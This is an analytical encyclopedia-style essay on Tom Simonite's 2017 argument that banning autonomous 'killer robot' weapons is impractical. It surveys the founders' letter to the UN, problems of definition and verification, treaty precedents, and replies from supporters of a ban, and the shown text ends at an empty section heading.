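# Tom Simonite's 2017 argument that banning "killer robots" is impractical

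## The 2017 letter to the UN and the article that answered it

On 20 August 2017 the founders of more than a hundred AI and robotics companies, including Elon Musk, sent the United Nations an open letter about the danger of autonomous weapons, which pick and attack their own targets once a person has switched them on. Campaigners and headline writers call these weapons killer robots. Two days later Tom Simonite, a journalist at the technology magazine Wired, responded with *Sorry, Banning 'Killer Robots' Just Isn't Practical* (2017), in which he wrote that trying to ban them outright was "probably a waste of time". His article is part of a longer argument over whether states can keep these weapons out of war by treaty.

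### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. A common one, which appears in the Yale Law Journal article *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, covers weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The definition depends on who decides to fire. South Korea and Israel have sentry guns that fall outside it because they find a target and alert an operator, who makes the decision. A homing torpedo also falls outside it because it steers itself towards a target that a person has already chosen.

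Other cases are harder to classify. In the World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017), Paul Scharre counted more than 30 countries with defensive systems that find, select and fire at incoming threats on their own. A human supervises and can step in, but no human could react fast enough to stop an anti-tank rocket unaided. On a plain reading, these systems already meet the definition, and they have protected ships, vehicles and bases for years. Scharre compared the trend to cars, which have taken over emergency braking, then lane keeping, then parking, with no single moment at which the driver stopped driving, so anyone drafting a ban has to decide how much autonomy is too much.

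### The forum and the meeting that did not happen

The founders addressed their letter to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose full title refers to weapons that may be "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects". Member states add protocols to the treaty that each prohibit or restrict a particular kind of weapon. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often cite a 1995 protocol that outlawed blinding lasers before any army had used them.

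CCW states held three informal meetings on autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2016. In December 2016 they made the talks formal by setting up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all members, that would meet for ten days in 2017 and report back (United Nations, 2017).

The CCW decides by consensus, so one objecting state can stop a proposal. In 2017 the treaty had 124 parties (it now has 128), and 19 governments had endorsed a ban. An op-ed in Defense One (2017) concluded that any of the other 105 could veto one, and that a binding treaty was at that stage "almost inconceivable". The arithmetic is right, but it slightly overstates how much the rule blocks in practice. Russia openly opposed creating the expert group and then let it through, according to *Diplomatic Efforts Falter*, a statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organisations pushing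 for a ban. Still, accepting a discussion group is a much smaller concession for a government than giving up a weapon. France, Britain and the United States supported the group but wanted it to concentrate on sharing good practice and on more openness about how states review the legality of new weapons. China had gone further and found that new international law was necessary.

The experts were due to meet for the first time on 21 August 2017. On 30 May, Matthew Rowland, the British ambassador who was to preside over the CCW that year, announced that the meeting was cancelled because several states had not paid their dues. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots put most of the blame on Brazil, which had last paid its CCW contributions in 2010 and owed 86 percent of the arrears across four disarmament treaties. *Money Woes Curtail 'Killer Robot' Talks* (Schmitt, 2017) reported that the decision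 halved the year's scheduled talks and that the remaining session, in November, would go ahead only if the funds lasted.

Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, was one of the letter's organisers. In an interview for IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he complained that the issue had stalled "for the want of a few hundred thousand dollars". He released the letter at a large AI conference in Melbourne, timed for the day the diplomats had originally been due to meet in Geneva.

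### What the founders wrote, and how many signed

*An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), published by the Future of Life Institute, runs to fewer than 300 words. The founders welcome the expert group, offer it their engineers' technical advice and regret that its session was cancelled. They fear that autonomous weapons would let people fight wars on a larger scale than ever and faster than anyone can follow. They also fear that despots and terrorists could use the weapons against civilians, and that hackers could turn them on anyone they choose. They warn that "once this Pandora's box is opened, it will be hard to close."

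They also say that company founders should be the ones to speak up because their own products "may be repurposed to develop autonomous weapons". Arms control specialists call such technology dual-use. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) traces the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, which applied it to technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful purposes. Today the term usually covers anything with both a civilian and a military use, which would include most of what the signatories sold.

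The founders ask the CCW's members to look for ways to prevent an arms race, protect civilians if someone misuses the weapons, and limit the instability the weapons could cause. The founders end by imploring the members to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The letter does not use the words "ban", "prohibition" or "treaty".

Musk signed as founder of SpaceX and co-founder of Tesla. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman signed for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Stuart Russell, some of the best-known AI researchers, qualified to sign because they had started companies. Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian firm that until then had been the only company to formally call for a ban, was the first to sign.

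Counts of the signatories differ. The university's press release, which the Future of Life Institute carries as *Killer robots* (2017), gives 116 founders from 26 countries, and most news outlets repeated that figure. The Institute's page for the letter shows 110 signatures, which matches the number of lines in the list below it. Some lines name several people, such as five from the Swiss firm Nnaisense and four from HiBot of Japan, so the list includes about 137 people in total.

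The list has probably grown as well. The page includes an invitation for more companies to contact Walsh, and it lists firms from Latvia and New Zealand, which are not among the 26 countries in the press release. Geopolitic.ro's *Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2021), a copy of the list that Walsh's university hosted, lacks three American entries that are on the Institute's list. So 116 was most likely the number of people on launch day, and 110 is a later count of entries.

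### Whether they asked for a ban

Much of the press reported, with reason, that the founders had demanded a ban. The press release opens by saying that the signatories urge the UN to "ban their use internationally". The Future of Life Institute's own news item, Conn (2017), is titled *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*. Fortune's headline for Morris (2017) was *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*, but the article observed that the letter itself was "more circumspect" than the press release.

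The omission is unlikely to be the result of loose drafting, because in July 2015 Walsh and others had published a letter that did call for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Meaningful human control is the standard that a person must keep real control over each use of force. *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, an article in The Conversation by one of the organisers, gave an early count of more than 2,700 signatures from AI and robotics researchers. Conn reported that over 20,000 people had signed by August 2017. *Elon Musk and 115 robotics experts write to the UN*, in IT Pro, noted that Musk and Suleyman signed both letters, and its reporter found it "slightly odd" that the second did not go as far as the first.

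The 2015 wording was milder than the demand of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted a comprehensive, pre-emptive ban on developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons. The word "offensive" left room for the missile defences that dozens of countries already had. In 2017 the founders asked for even less than the 2015 wording did.

Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar at Yale, called the vagueness "clearly intentional". The Cipher Brief's *Killer Robots Drive Concern but Odds of Ban Less Clear*, a commentary from late August 2017, quotes her and goes on to argue that the signatories agreed about the danger but had no consensus on the remedy. This is plausible, but it is inferred from comparing texts, and the commentary quotes no founder who balked at a ban.

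Mary-Anne Williams, a roboticist in Sydney who had signed the stronger 2015 letter, was among the experts whose reactions IEEE Spectrum collected. By 2017 she thought that enforcing a ban would be "highly problematic" and that a ban could not be the only strategy. This is limited evidence, but some of the company founders who signed the 2017 letter may well have had the same doubts.

The people who promoted the 2017 letter explicitly supported a ban. Walsh told IEEE Spectrum that an international ban, like those on chemical weapons and blinding lasers, was "likely the best way" to limit these technologies on the battlefield. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the press release, Gariepy wanted the weapons "banned on an international scale" and Russell wanted a treaty banning them. The newspapers therefore reported the organisers' aim correctly but misdescribed the letter that more than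 a hundred founders had signed.

### Simonite's answer

Simonite was among the first to point out that the letter did not call for a ban. He describes as misleading the headlines in The Guardian and The Washington Post that said Musk and the other founders had called for one, and he notes that one of the letter's organisers had suggested the same. But his own summary, that the founders were offering technical advice to a UN committee, understates what they asked for. They offer advice in one sentence and spend more of the letter pressing governments to act.

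Simonite agreed with the founders about the danger, conceding that their warning that autonomous machines could be weapons of terror "makes sense". He then immediately argued that a ban was impractical.

Simonite qualifies that verdict with "outright" and "probably". The headline drops both words, although the article begins by correcting other people's headlines. The qualifications limit what the article claims. Someone can believe that a total ban would fail and still want states to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, a position Simonite's sentence doesn't exclude.

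The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reproduces the opening of Simonite's article on its site. The excerpt ends with his conclusion that a ban is impractical, before any argument for it, so it is not enough to attribute a particular objection to him, such as that the technology is dual-use or that cheating would be hard to catch.

The argument may have come from Gregory C. Allen, then a fellow at CNAS. CNAS lists the article under his name, which suggests that Simonite quoted or consulted him, although the passage itself does not mention him. A month earlier, in *AI Could Revolutionize War as much as Nukes* (2017), Simonite had covered a report on AI and national security that Allen co-wrote. That article begins with an 1899 treaty in which the leading powers banned the military use of aircraft. They let it lapse five years later, and aircraft then contributed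 to the slaughter of the First World War. "Some technologies are so powerful as to be irresistible," Allen told Simonite. The August article may well make a similar argument, but that is a guess.

Simonite's article seems to have drawn no published reply that mentions it by name. It has since appeared mostly as a citation. One online encyclopedia's entry on the AI arms race cites it as the only source for the statement that many experts expect attempts at a complete ban to fail, though one journalist's verdict is weak support for that claim. The entry cites two other works, from 2009 and 2013, for the reason it gives, that violations would be extremely hard to detect.

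Other writers reached similar conclusions in the same weeks without mentioning Simonite. A writer in The Cipher Brief credited "a few astute observers" with noticing that the letter contained no call for a ban, named only Crootof, and argued that banning weapons successfully is "really hard". Jacob Turner, writing in The Spectator about a week after the letter, still read it as a call for a ban. His article, *We should regulate, not ban killer robots*, compared the signatories to King Canute ordering back the sea, partly because AI is increasingly multi-purpose and governments would struggle to outlaw just one application. IEEE Spectrum had already listed the "minimal separation between commercial and military technology" among the main criticisms of a ban, so the dual-use objection was in print within days of the letter, whether or not Simonite also made it.

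## Why critics hold that a ban cannot work

Critics of a ban have made four arguments that would support Simonite's conclusion. They say that inspectors could not check whether states were complying, that nobody can define what the ban would cover, that armies would not give up such useful weapons, and that existing law is already sufficient. The argument about existing law would apply even if a ban could work perfectly, because it makes a ban undesirable rather than impractical.

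### Inspectors could not see the difference

The verification argument is that rival states will give up a weapon only if they can check that the others have done the same, and that autonomy is very hard to check because it comes from software that runs on hardware with many legitimate uses.

Evan Ackerman, an editor at IEEE Spectrum, made an early version of this argument in reply to the researchers' 2015 letter. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots* reports that he thought almost nothing prevented anyone who wanted such weapons from building them. Companies want quadcopters that fly longer, carry more and operate more autonomously, because customers want things like delivery drones. Armies want the same improvements. Ackerman thought small commercial quadcopters might already be as advanced as small military ones, and much cheaper.

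An inspector can't tell from a drone's hardware whether it will attack without a person's approval, which is what a ban on autonomous weapons forbids. A camera drone that follows a cyclist uses software to find the cyclist in the video, predict where they will go next and steer to keep them in the frame. An armed drone that follows a soldier can use the same airframe, camera and tracking software, plus an explosive charge. An inspector would find the charge, but the ban allows armed drones that wait for a person's approval. With the same hardware, the program can either send a picture to an operator and wait, or attack once the tracker has locked on.

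Inspectors might be able to tell from a robot's software whether it is lethal, but the owner could change the software the next day. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, says the difference between a lethal and a non-lethal robot may be "a few lines of code or a switch", which the owner could remove before an inspection or add after it. The article comes from a long-standing supporter of a ban, which gives the admission some weight. It also says that investigators can prove fairly easily that someone has used a blinding laser, but that an army could probably hide that a weapon had chosen its own target.

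Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, and states have still managed to limit many of them, so dual use alone doesn't prevent arms control. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe tried to work out when it does. They start from the trade-off that an agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that it exposes a state's other secrets. Two properties of a technology make this trade-off easier or harder.

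Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use of a technology. It is low when the military and civilian versions look alike, are made the same way, are deployed in similar patterns, and can be quickly converted from one to the other. States then need more intrusive inspections. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, an inspector checking one weapon will also learn about many other things.

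| Military and civilian versions | Range of uses | What follows for arms control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Few obstacles | Long-range rockets since 1970 |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them | Nuclear technology |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | States restrict inspections or rely on their own intelligence | Warships |
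| Hard to tell apart | Wide | A "dead zone": inspections are necessary but reveal too much | Cyber weapons, and drones since 2006 |

The superpowers' talks on anti-satellite weapons show how the dead zone works. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that it was not a weapon, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. Inspections might have helped, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information inspections disclosed could "create an unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks failed, even though both sides recognised that an arms race in space could make war more likely.

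Vaynman and Volpe date drones' entry into the dead zone to 2006, as commercial competition made small unarmed ones cheap and common. Under an agreement to limit armed drones, inspectors might visit a civilian factory to check that it wasn't secretly building them. The inspectors would also see production lines that their own country might want to bomb or sabotage in a war, and power systems that its drone companies might want to copy.

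Autonomous weapons fit these conditions even better than drones do. An inspector would have to tell a permitted military machine from a forbidden one, which is harder than telling a military machine from a civilian one. Permitted and forbidden machines both carry weapons and belong to the same units, and a software update turns one into the other. An army that let a rival inspect its targeting software would also show the rival how to fool it. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI "will face insurmountable challenges".

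Hickey's *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) extends their framework to the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. The computing power that runs a climate model can also run simulations for strategic military planning, and a developer could adapt a medical diagnosis model to sort casualties on a battlefield. Hickey finds that military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart at most stages of development, though the difficulty varies a good deal by stage.

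"Insurmountable" overstates the evidence. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies but excluded any that only improve other weapons, as autonomy does, so their conclusion about AI is an extrapolation. They note that the excluded technologies would have fitted their theory because no treaty limits them, but they concede that states had little reason to want such treaties. The dead zone holds only five cases, including motor vehicles, for which they list no failed negotiation, and biological weapons, which states banned without any means of verification. The study supports a narrower prediction, that states will not agree on a ban they can verify.

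### Nobody can say where autonomy begins

A ban has to define the weapons it forbids, and critics argue that any definition will either include weapons that armies already own and intend to keep or leave out the ones that campaigners fear.

Paul Scharre made this argument in the World Economic Forum commentary that compared weapons to cars, published on 4 September 2017, two weeks after the founders' letter. He called terminology one of the biggest challenges in the debate and pointed out that the researchers who asked for a ban in 2015 had not defined "offensive" or "meaningful human control".

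Limiting a ban to "offensive" autonomous weapons would not have made it purely pre-emptive, because Israel's Harpy drone was in service long before the founders wrote their letter. A crew launches the Harpy towards an area where they expect enemy radars. It circles there and, if it detects a radar signal, dives into the transmitter without anyone approving that particular target. Missile defences also fire on their own, but a treaty could exempt them as defensive. That exemption would not cover the Harpy, which is an attacking weapon.

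Experts disagree on how to classify individual weapons. In *We can't terminate killer robots*, an Irish Times reprint of his Guardian column of 22 August 2017, Philip Ball writes that killer robots are "arguably already here". His examples are Taranis, an experimental British combat drone, and the SGR-A1, a sentry gun on South Korea's border. The Yale Law Journal article's definition excludes weapons like the SGR-A1.

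Governments have an interest in how autonomous weapons are defined. Britain defined an autonomous system as one that can understand higher intent and orders. British Army Major Kathleen McKendrick, then a visiting fellow at the think tank Chatham House, defended that definition in the World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer* (2018), but accepted that such a system almost certainly doesn't exist and may never exist. Britain could therefore sign a ban that used this definition without giving up anything. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots uses a much broader definition, which covers any machine that performs its task without immediate human intervention.

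A strict definition also causes problems. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes a hypothetical four-legged robot that carries explosives to a set of coordinates and explodes on arrival. While it is walking, the military outpost there becomes a makeshift hospital. The robot has almost no intelligence, but it is dangerous because nobody checks the target at the last minute. A rule against it would begin to cover cruise missiles too, since commanders can do little to redirect them after launch. States would insist on wording that kept their existing missiles legal.

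Scharre still wanted states to agree on rules, but on what people must do in war instead of what machines may do, because technology keeps changing and "humans stay the same". By 2017 there were several versions of that principle, such as "appropriate human judgment" and "appropriate human involvement". In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) describe what makes military AI hard to control and set out steps that governments could take now to give future agreements a better chance.

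### Armies would want the weapons too much

In July 2017, Simonite covered *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a study by Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan for the Belfer Center at Harvard. They judged that preventing wider military use of AI was likely impossible and proposed that governments try to manage it instead. Allen told Simonite that some technologies are irresistible and that "militaries around the world have essentially come to the same conclusion" about AI.

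This argument assumes that autonomy gives an army a real advantage, and that an army that gives it up can't count on its enemies to do the same. Scharre's commentary gives the example of stealth drones, which several major powers were developing to enter enemy airspace, where they would have little or no contact with their controllers. An army could restrict these drones to fixed targets that a person had approved in advance. But for a drone to attack new targets it found on the way, the army would have to let it select targets itself. Scharre added that no country had said it intended to build autonomous weapons, but few had renounced them.

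*Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* concedes that military strategists don't want to restrict their options while bad actors keep theirs. Some of those bad actors are militant groups, which don't sign treaties and could assemble a crude autonomous weapon from civilian parts.

Ball reached a similar conclusion from the history of the arms trade. He wrote that war has always used the most advanced technology available, and that someone has always profited from it. He compared telling arms dealers not to make killer robots to telling soft-drinks manufacturers that "they can’t make orangeade". The comparison is too broad, since it would apply equally to chemical weapons, which governments did outlaw. Ball shared the campaigners' horror of robot soldiers, but he objected mainly that the debate concentrated on the technology when the underlying problem was war.

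The Belfer Center study supports Simonite's conclusion less than it first seems to, because Allen and Chan were writing about military AI as a whole. A government could accept that AI will spread through its armed forces and still agree to give up one use of it. Vaynman and Volpe also doubt that military advantage is enough to explain why states fail to limit weapons. The anti-satellite talks failed even though both sides would have gained from a limit. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, armies' desire for autonomous weapons is less of an obstacle than Ball supposed, but states that did want a ban would still face the verification problem.

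### Existing law may already be enough

Vice's reporter agreed with much of what Ackerman wrote but observed that the futility of a ban "isn’t really an argument against a ban". A government can pass a law that it expects people to break. To show that states shouldn't try, a critic has to argue that a ban is unnecessary or harmful.

Britain and the United States held that existing rules were enough. According to the New Statesman, the Ministry of Defence responded to the founders' letter by saying that Britain did not support a pre-emptive ban but had no intention of developing the weapons. Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* reports that the United States argued that its policy already required military personnel to keep control, and that premature regulation could slow down vital AI research. Such a policy is a weaker assurance than a law, since a government can rewrite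 its own policy and the policy doesn't bind anyone else.

McKendrick, writing in a personal capacity, made the argument on legal grounds. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. She argued that only a moral agent can make that judgement and that a machine will never be one, so the law "already effectively prohibits" any weapon that would have to make it alone. If so, a new treaty would add little. But a law-abiding state would also give up very little by signing one, so her argument supports indifference to a ban more than opposition to it.

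Two American law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, went further and argued that a ban could do harm. The subtitle of their 2013 essay *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* includes the phrase "Why a Ban Won't Work", but they object to an outright ban "even if it could be made effective". In *Armed Robots*, published in The New Republic, they write that nobody knows how far automation might reduce the suffering that war causes, and that it would be morally wrong not to pursue whatever reduction is possible. They especially criticized banning research before anyone could see its benefits. Instead of a ban, their 2013 essay recommends codes of conduct that develop gradually out of the existing law of war.

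Others thought the benefit was at least possible. Ball suggested that a robot with biometric sensors might judge whether someone is a threat better than a frightened soldier could. Scharre distinguished between questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a person is holding a rifle or a rake, and questions of judgement, such as how many civilian deaths are proportionate. Machines might eventually answer the factual questions well.

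Even so, the benefit may not depend on autonomy. As the Vice piece points out, software that can tell a civilian from a combatant could give that information to a soldier, who would decide whether to fire. Full autonomy would save additional lives only where the soldier slows the decision or makes it worse.

### What a narrower treaty would escape

Simonite objected to banning autonomous weapons "outright", and the definition problem is most serious for a ban of that kind. A total ban needs a general definition of autonomy, whereas a treaty on particular weapons only has to describe those weapons. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* proposes that states start from the moral principle that machines should not make life-and-death decisions, and leave marginal cases for later. States would make exceptions for missile defences such as the American Aegis and Israel's Iron Dome, and would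 build support for a ban around the weapons that almost everyone rejects.

The argument from military advantage applies to any treaty, total or partial, that covers weapons armies badly want. It is a weak argument against banning weapons such as autonomous systems that can launch nuclear warheads, which the same article says no nation should want.

If existing law is sufficient, states don't need a new treaty of any kind. The possibility that some autonomous weapons could save civilians is an objection only to a ban that covers those weapons. Anderson and Waxman accepted that autonomous weapons might need some special regulation.

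Verification is the hardest problem for a narrower treaty to avoid, and narrowing can make it worse. Inspectors could check a ban on all armed drones by looking for the weapons, but to check a ban on only those that attack without approval, they would have to examine the software. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, monitoring how others use a technology rather than what they own. They admit that a state could then respond only after the damage was done. With autonomous weapons, it might not be able to respond even then, because an attack that a person approved can look just like one that nobody approved. Hickey's proposals include limits on specific weapon platforms, which inspectors can count, but the limits would apply whether or not a person was in control.

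## How supporters of a ban reply

Most replies to the argument that a ban is impractical predate Simonite's article, so they don't address it directly. After Evan Ackerman criticised the researchers' letter in the summer of 2015, Stuart Russell, Toby Walsh and the physicist Max Tegmark, who were among the people behind it, answered him in IEEE Spectrum with *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons*. Tegmark (2015) announced another joint reply in *Wallace defends AI weapons*, this one to a former US army officer who had called their proposal "unrealistic and dangerous". The fullest rebuttal came in late 2016, when Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic answered 16 of the critics' arguments one by one.

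### A treaty does not have to stop everyone

Supporters of a ban can accept Ackerman's point that determined people could build autonomous weapons anyway, because they are mainly worried about scale. The 2015 letter, which Human Rights Watch quotes, predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", since they need no rare or expensive raw materials and every significant military power could mass-produce them. A militia that arms a dozen quadcopters is dangerous, but an arms industry that makes them by the hundred thousand is much more dangerous. A treaty can restrain that industry, because governments that joined could not order the weapons and companies in those countries would lose their main customers.

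Supporters also expect a treaty to stigmatise the weapon, so that even governments that don't join would face political consequences for using it. Walsh wrote in The Conversation that some states had broken or never joined the bans on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, but that "severe stigmatisation has limited their use". Human Rights Watch adds that a total ban is easier to enforce than restrictions, because nobody has to work out whether each use stayed within the rules.

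The argument about scale answers the worry about militias well, but it is weaker against the worry about armies, which could buy permitted remote-controlled drones in bulk and later change the software. Human Rights Watch wants states to outlaw such conversions, but to protect civilian robotics it would ban research only if the technology has no other use or if the developer explicitly intends it for these weapons. Most of the necessary software would therefore stay legal. Under a total ban, investigators would also still have to prove that no person approved a particular attack.

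### What held the earlier bans together

Supporters rely heavily on precedent. Human Rights Watch points out that opponents of the landmine and cluster munition treaties often said such bans would never be possible. But the earlier bans held for different reasons, only some of which apply to autonomous weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best precedent for controlling dual-use technology. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that many of the chemicals and much of the equipment have civilian uses, and that a state can easily hide production. States therefore have to declare their plants and admit inspectors from a permanent organisation. They have declared 97 production facilities, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that most have been verifiably destroyed.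 A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a "challenge inspection", although *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has ever taken place. The convention has not stopped every violation. Syrian forces used chemical weapons after Syria joined in 2013.

Inspectors can enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention largely because they are looking for a substance. They can take a sample of a nerve agent, and an army needs large amounts of it to fight. Armies also gave up a weapon that works poorly against troops with masks and protective suits. The technology in autonomous weapons has both civilian and military uses, as chemicals do, but inspectors can't detect autonomy by taking a sample, and armies expect these weapons to work well.

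The pre-emptive 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, so it looks more like what campaigners want. Human Rights Watch says a shared horror of blinding helped persuade states to adopt it, even though they had not agreed that the lasers broke existing law. Walsh notes that China and the United States had both developed such lasers before the ban took effect, and that no army was using them in battle in 2015. This is good evidence that states will sometimes leave a weapon unused without anyone checking. But they gave up very little, because the protocol covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, and armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs.

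Many people feel a similar horror at autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch cites a 2013 American survey in which 68 percent of those with a view opposed them, as did 73 percent of active-duty military personnel. It also cites a 2015 survey in which 67 percent wanted an international ban, but that survey reached only 1,002 people in 54 countries, or about 19 per country. Autonomous weapons are more useful than blinding lasers, however. The ethicist Wendell Wallach, who thinks machines should not make life-and-death decisions about people, conceded in an essay for IEET, a technology ethics institute, that these weapons offer "some clear benefits".

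The treaties on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) show what states can do without the great powers, since the United States, Russia and China never joined either one. Supporters of the treaties left the consensus forum, agreed on rules among themselves and relied on stigma to influence the states that didn't join. By 2015, according to Walsh, states had destroyed 46 million anti-personnel mines. Mines and cluster bombs are also physical objects that investigators can identify after an attack.

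The war in Ukraine has shown the limits of this approach. Russia has used landmines and cluster munitions extensively, and from 2023 the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions, although many US allies had banned them. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, then gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty, and all five had left by early 2026. Ukraine, also a member, announced that it was suspending its obligations.

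More than 150 states remain in the landmine treaty, so it has not collapsed. But the countries that left were those with the most reason to expect an invasion by a neighbour that had never joined. A ban on autonomous weapons without the major military powers would put its members in the same position, and they would give up a weapon that is probably more useful than a mine.

Walsh also counted biological weapons among the UN's successes, which is a poor example. The Biological Weapons Convention has 187 parties but, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains, no formal means of verification. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. States have tried for decades to add inspections. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, say these efforts have failed because governments and private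 companies are both involved, research skills have spread around the world, and most of the technology is dual-use. They expect military AI to be an even harder problem.

### What inspectors could check

Nuclear arms control is the main reason to hope that verification can work. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits agreed by Washington and Moscow, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest verification system in each of these three groups has had no known major failure, though states have seldom put these systems to a serious test. Weaker systems did fail. Under earlier rules, inspectors checked the nuclear sites that governments had declared and missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

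Baker found that all the strongest verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers, for example, accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. This helps supporters of a ban, because it suggests that a treaty with poor verification can be a first step. But Baker's lessons for AI apply only to training large models on thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could find and count. The software that lets a small drone follow a person doesn't need a data centre, so those lessons don't apply to it.

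Nuclear inspectors can also measure something physical. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles, one banned and one allowed, that looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. AI has no equivalent, and researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring the computing power that armed forces use to develop AI. This would help only if more computing power means more danger, which they present as an untested hypothesis.

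Other work from 2025 is about general-purpose AI and starts from favourable assumptions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes "substantial political will" for cooperation, which critics say is missing for autonomous weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes an ideal check, which would reveal whether a state is complying and nothing else. Cryptographers are working on something similar, a way to prove mathematically that a computer ran a particular model without disclosing the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a test in which one such proof took 803 seconds to produce for a moderately sized language model. An army could produce the proof after a battle, so the delay might not matter, but it would show only which program had run, not whether a person had approved the attack.

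Supporters of a ban have proposed two ways to check for human approval. When IEEE Spectrum asked Ryan Gariepy, the first founder to sign the 2017 letter, how a ban might work, he could not name a feature that makes a weapon fully autonomous and is easy for an outsider to audit. He suggested tracing each attack to the person who authorised it. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already gone further. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* (2016), he wrote that he and a colleague, Juergen Altmann, had proposed "cryptographic proof of accountable human control".

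Each weapon could record what the operator saw and the command to fire. The army would keep the recording secret but immediately give inspectors a short code calculated from it. If someone later questioned an attack, the army would hand over the recording and inspectors would recalculate the code, which would not match the original if the recording had been changed.

Putting recorders on weapons would avoid much of the secrecy problem, since inspectors would see the details only of disputed attacks. It would also let a state that had kept the rules prove it. But a state that wanted to cheat could use weapons without recorders and deny that they were its own, and a recording can't show whether the operator thought about the decision or just pressed a button. This is the most relevant idea available, but it is still only a proposal.

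### Putting the rule on the person

Supporters reply in part that the problem of definition can be settled later. Human Rights Watch found that negotiators of the landmine, cluster munition and blinding laser treaties settled their definitions at the end. The cluster munition talks began with a promise to ban cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians", and states worked out later which ones did. This is a fair reply to anyone who refuses to start talks without a definition. But it shows only that states can find a definition when they want a treaty, and the weapons they defined in those cases were objects with visible parts.

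A more ambitious answer is to require meaningful human control, a term that Article 36, a British non-profit, coined in 2013. Like the rules that Scharre wanted, this requirement governs what a person must do instead of what a machine can do. An armed drone would be legal only when an operator examines each target and decides whether to attack. Campaigners still consider this a ban. Human Rights Watch (2015) called a prohibition a negative obligation and human control a positive one, and said that "the result is the same".

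Requiring "meaningful human control" replaces the question of how autonomous a machine is with the question of how much control is enough, which is closer to what people actually object to. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* observed in 2015 that the term had united opponents of the weapons although there was "no real sense of what it means". Human Rights Watch wants a person to control the choice of target in each attack, and rejects the view that careful design and a responsible decision to launch are enough. Gariepy saw a difficulty with this, because a person who authorises a weapon might be approving one shot, or an attack on one target for a set period. A government could accept the principle and then choose the loosest reading, so states would still have to agree on how much control is enough.

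Campaigners also have to exempt the missile defences that dozens of countries rely on, and they give different reasons for doing so. Walsh exempted the Phalanx, a gun that protects ships from incoming missiles, because it is defensive. Human Rights Watch called such systems automatic rather than autonomous, since they follow a fixed sequence in a predictable setting. Russell told Communications of the ACM that nobody was discussing a treaty against anti-missile missiles, "as they don't kill anyone".

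Russell's reason is the clearest because it depends on the target. A sentry gun on a border is arguably defensive, but Walsh himself cited South Korea's SGR-A1, which he said has an automatic mode, as a robot that can kill without human intervention. A rule about targets would exempt the Phalanx but still forbid the sentry gun from firing at people on its own.

### Whether armies would lose much

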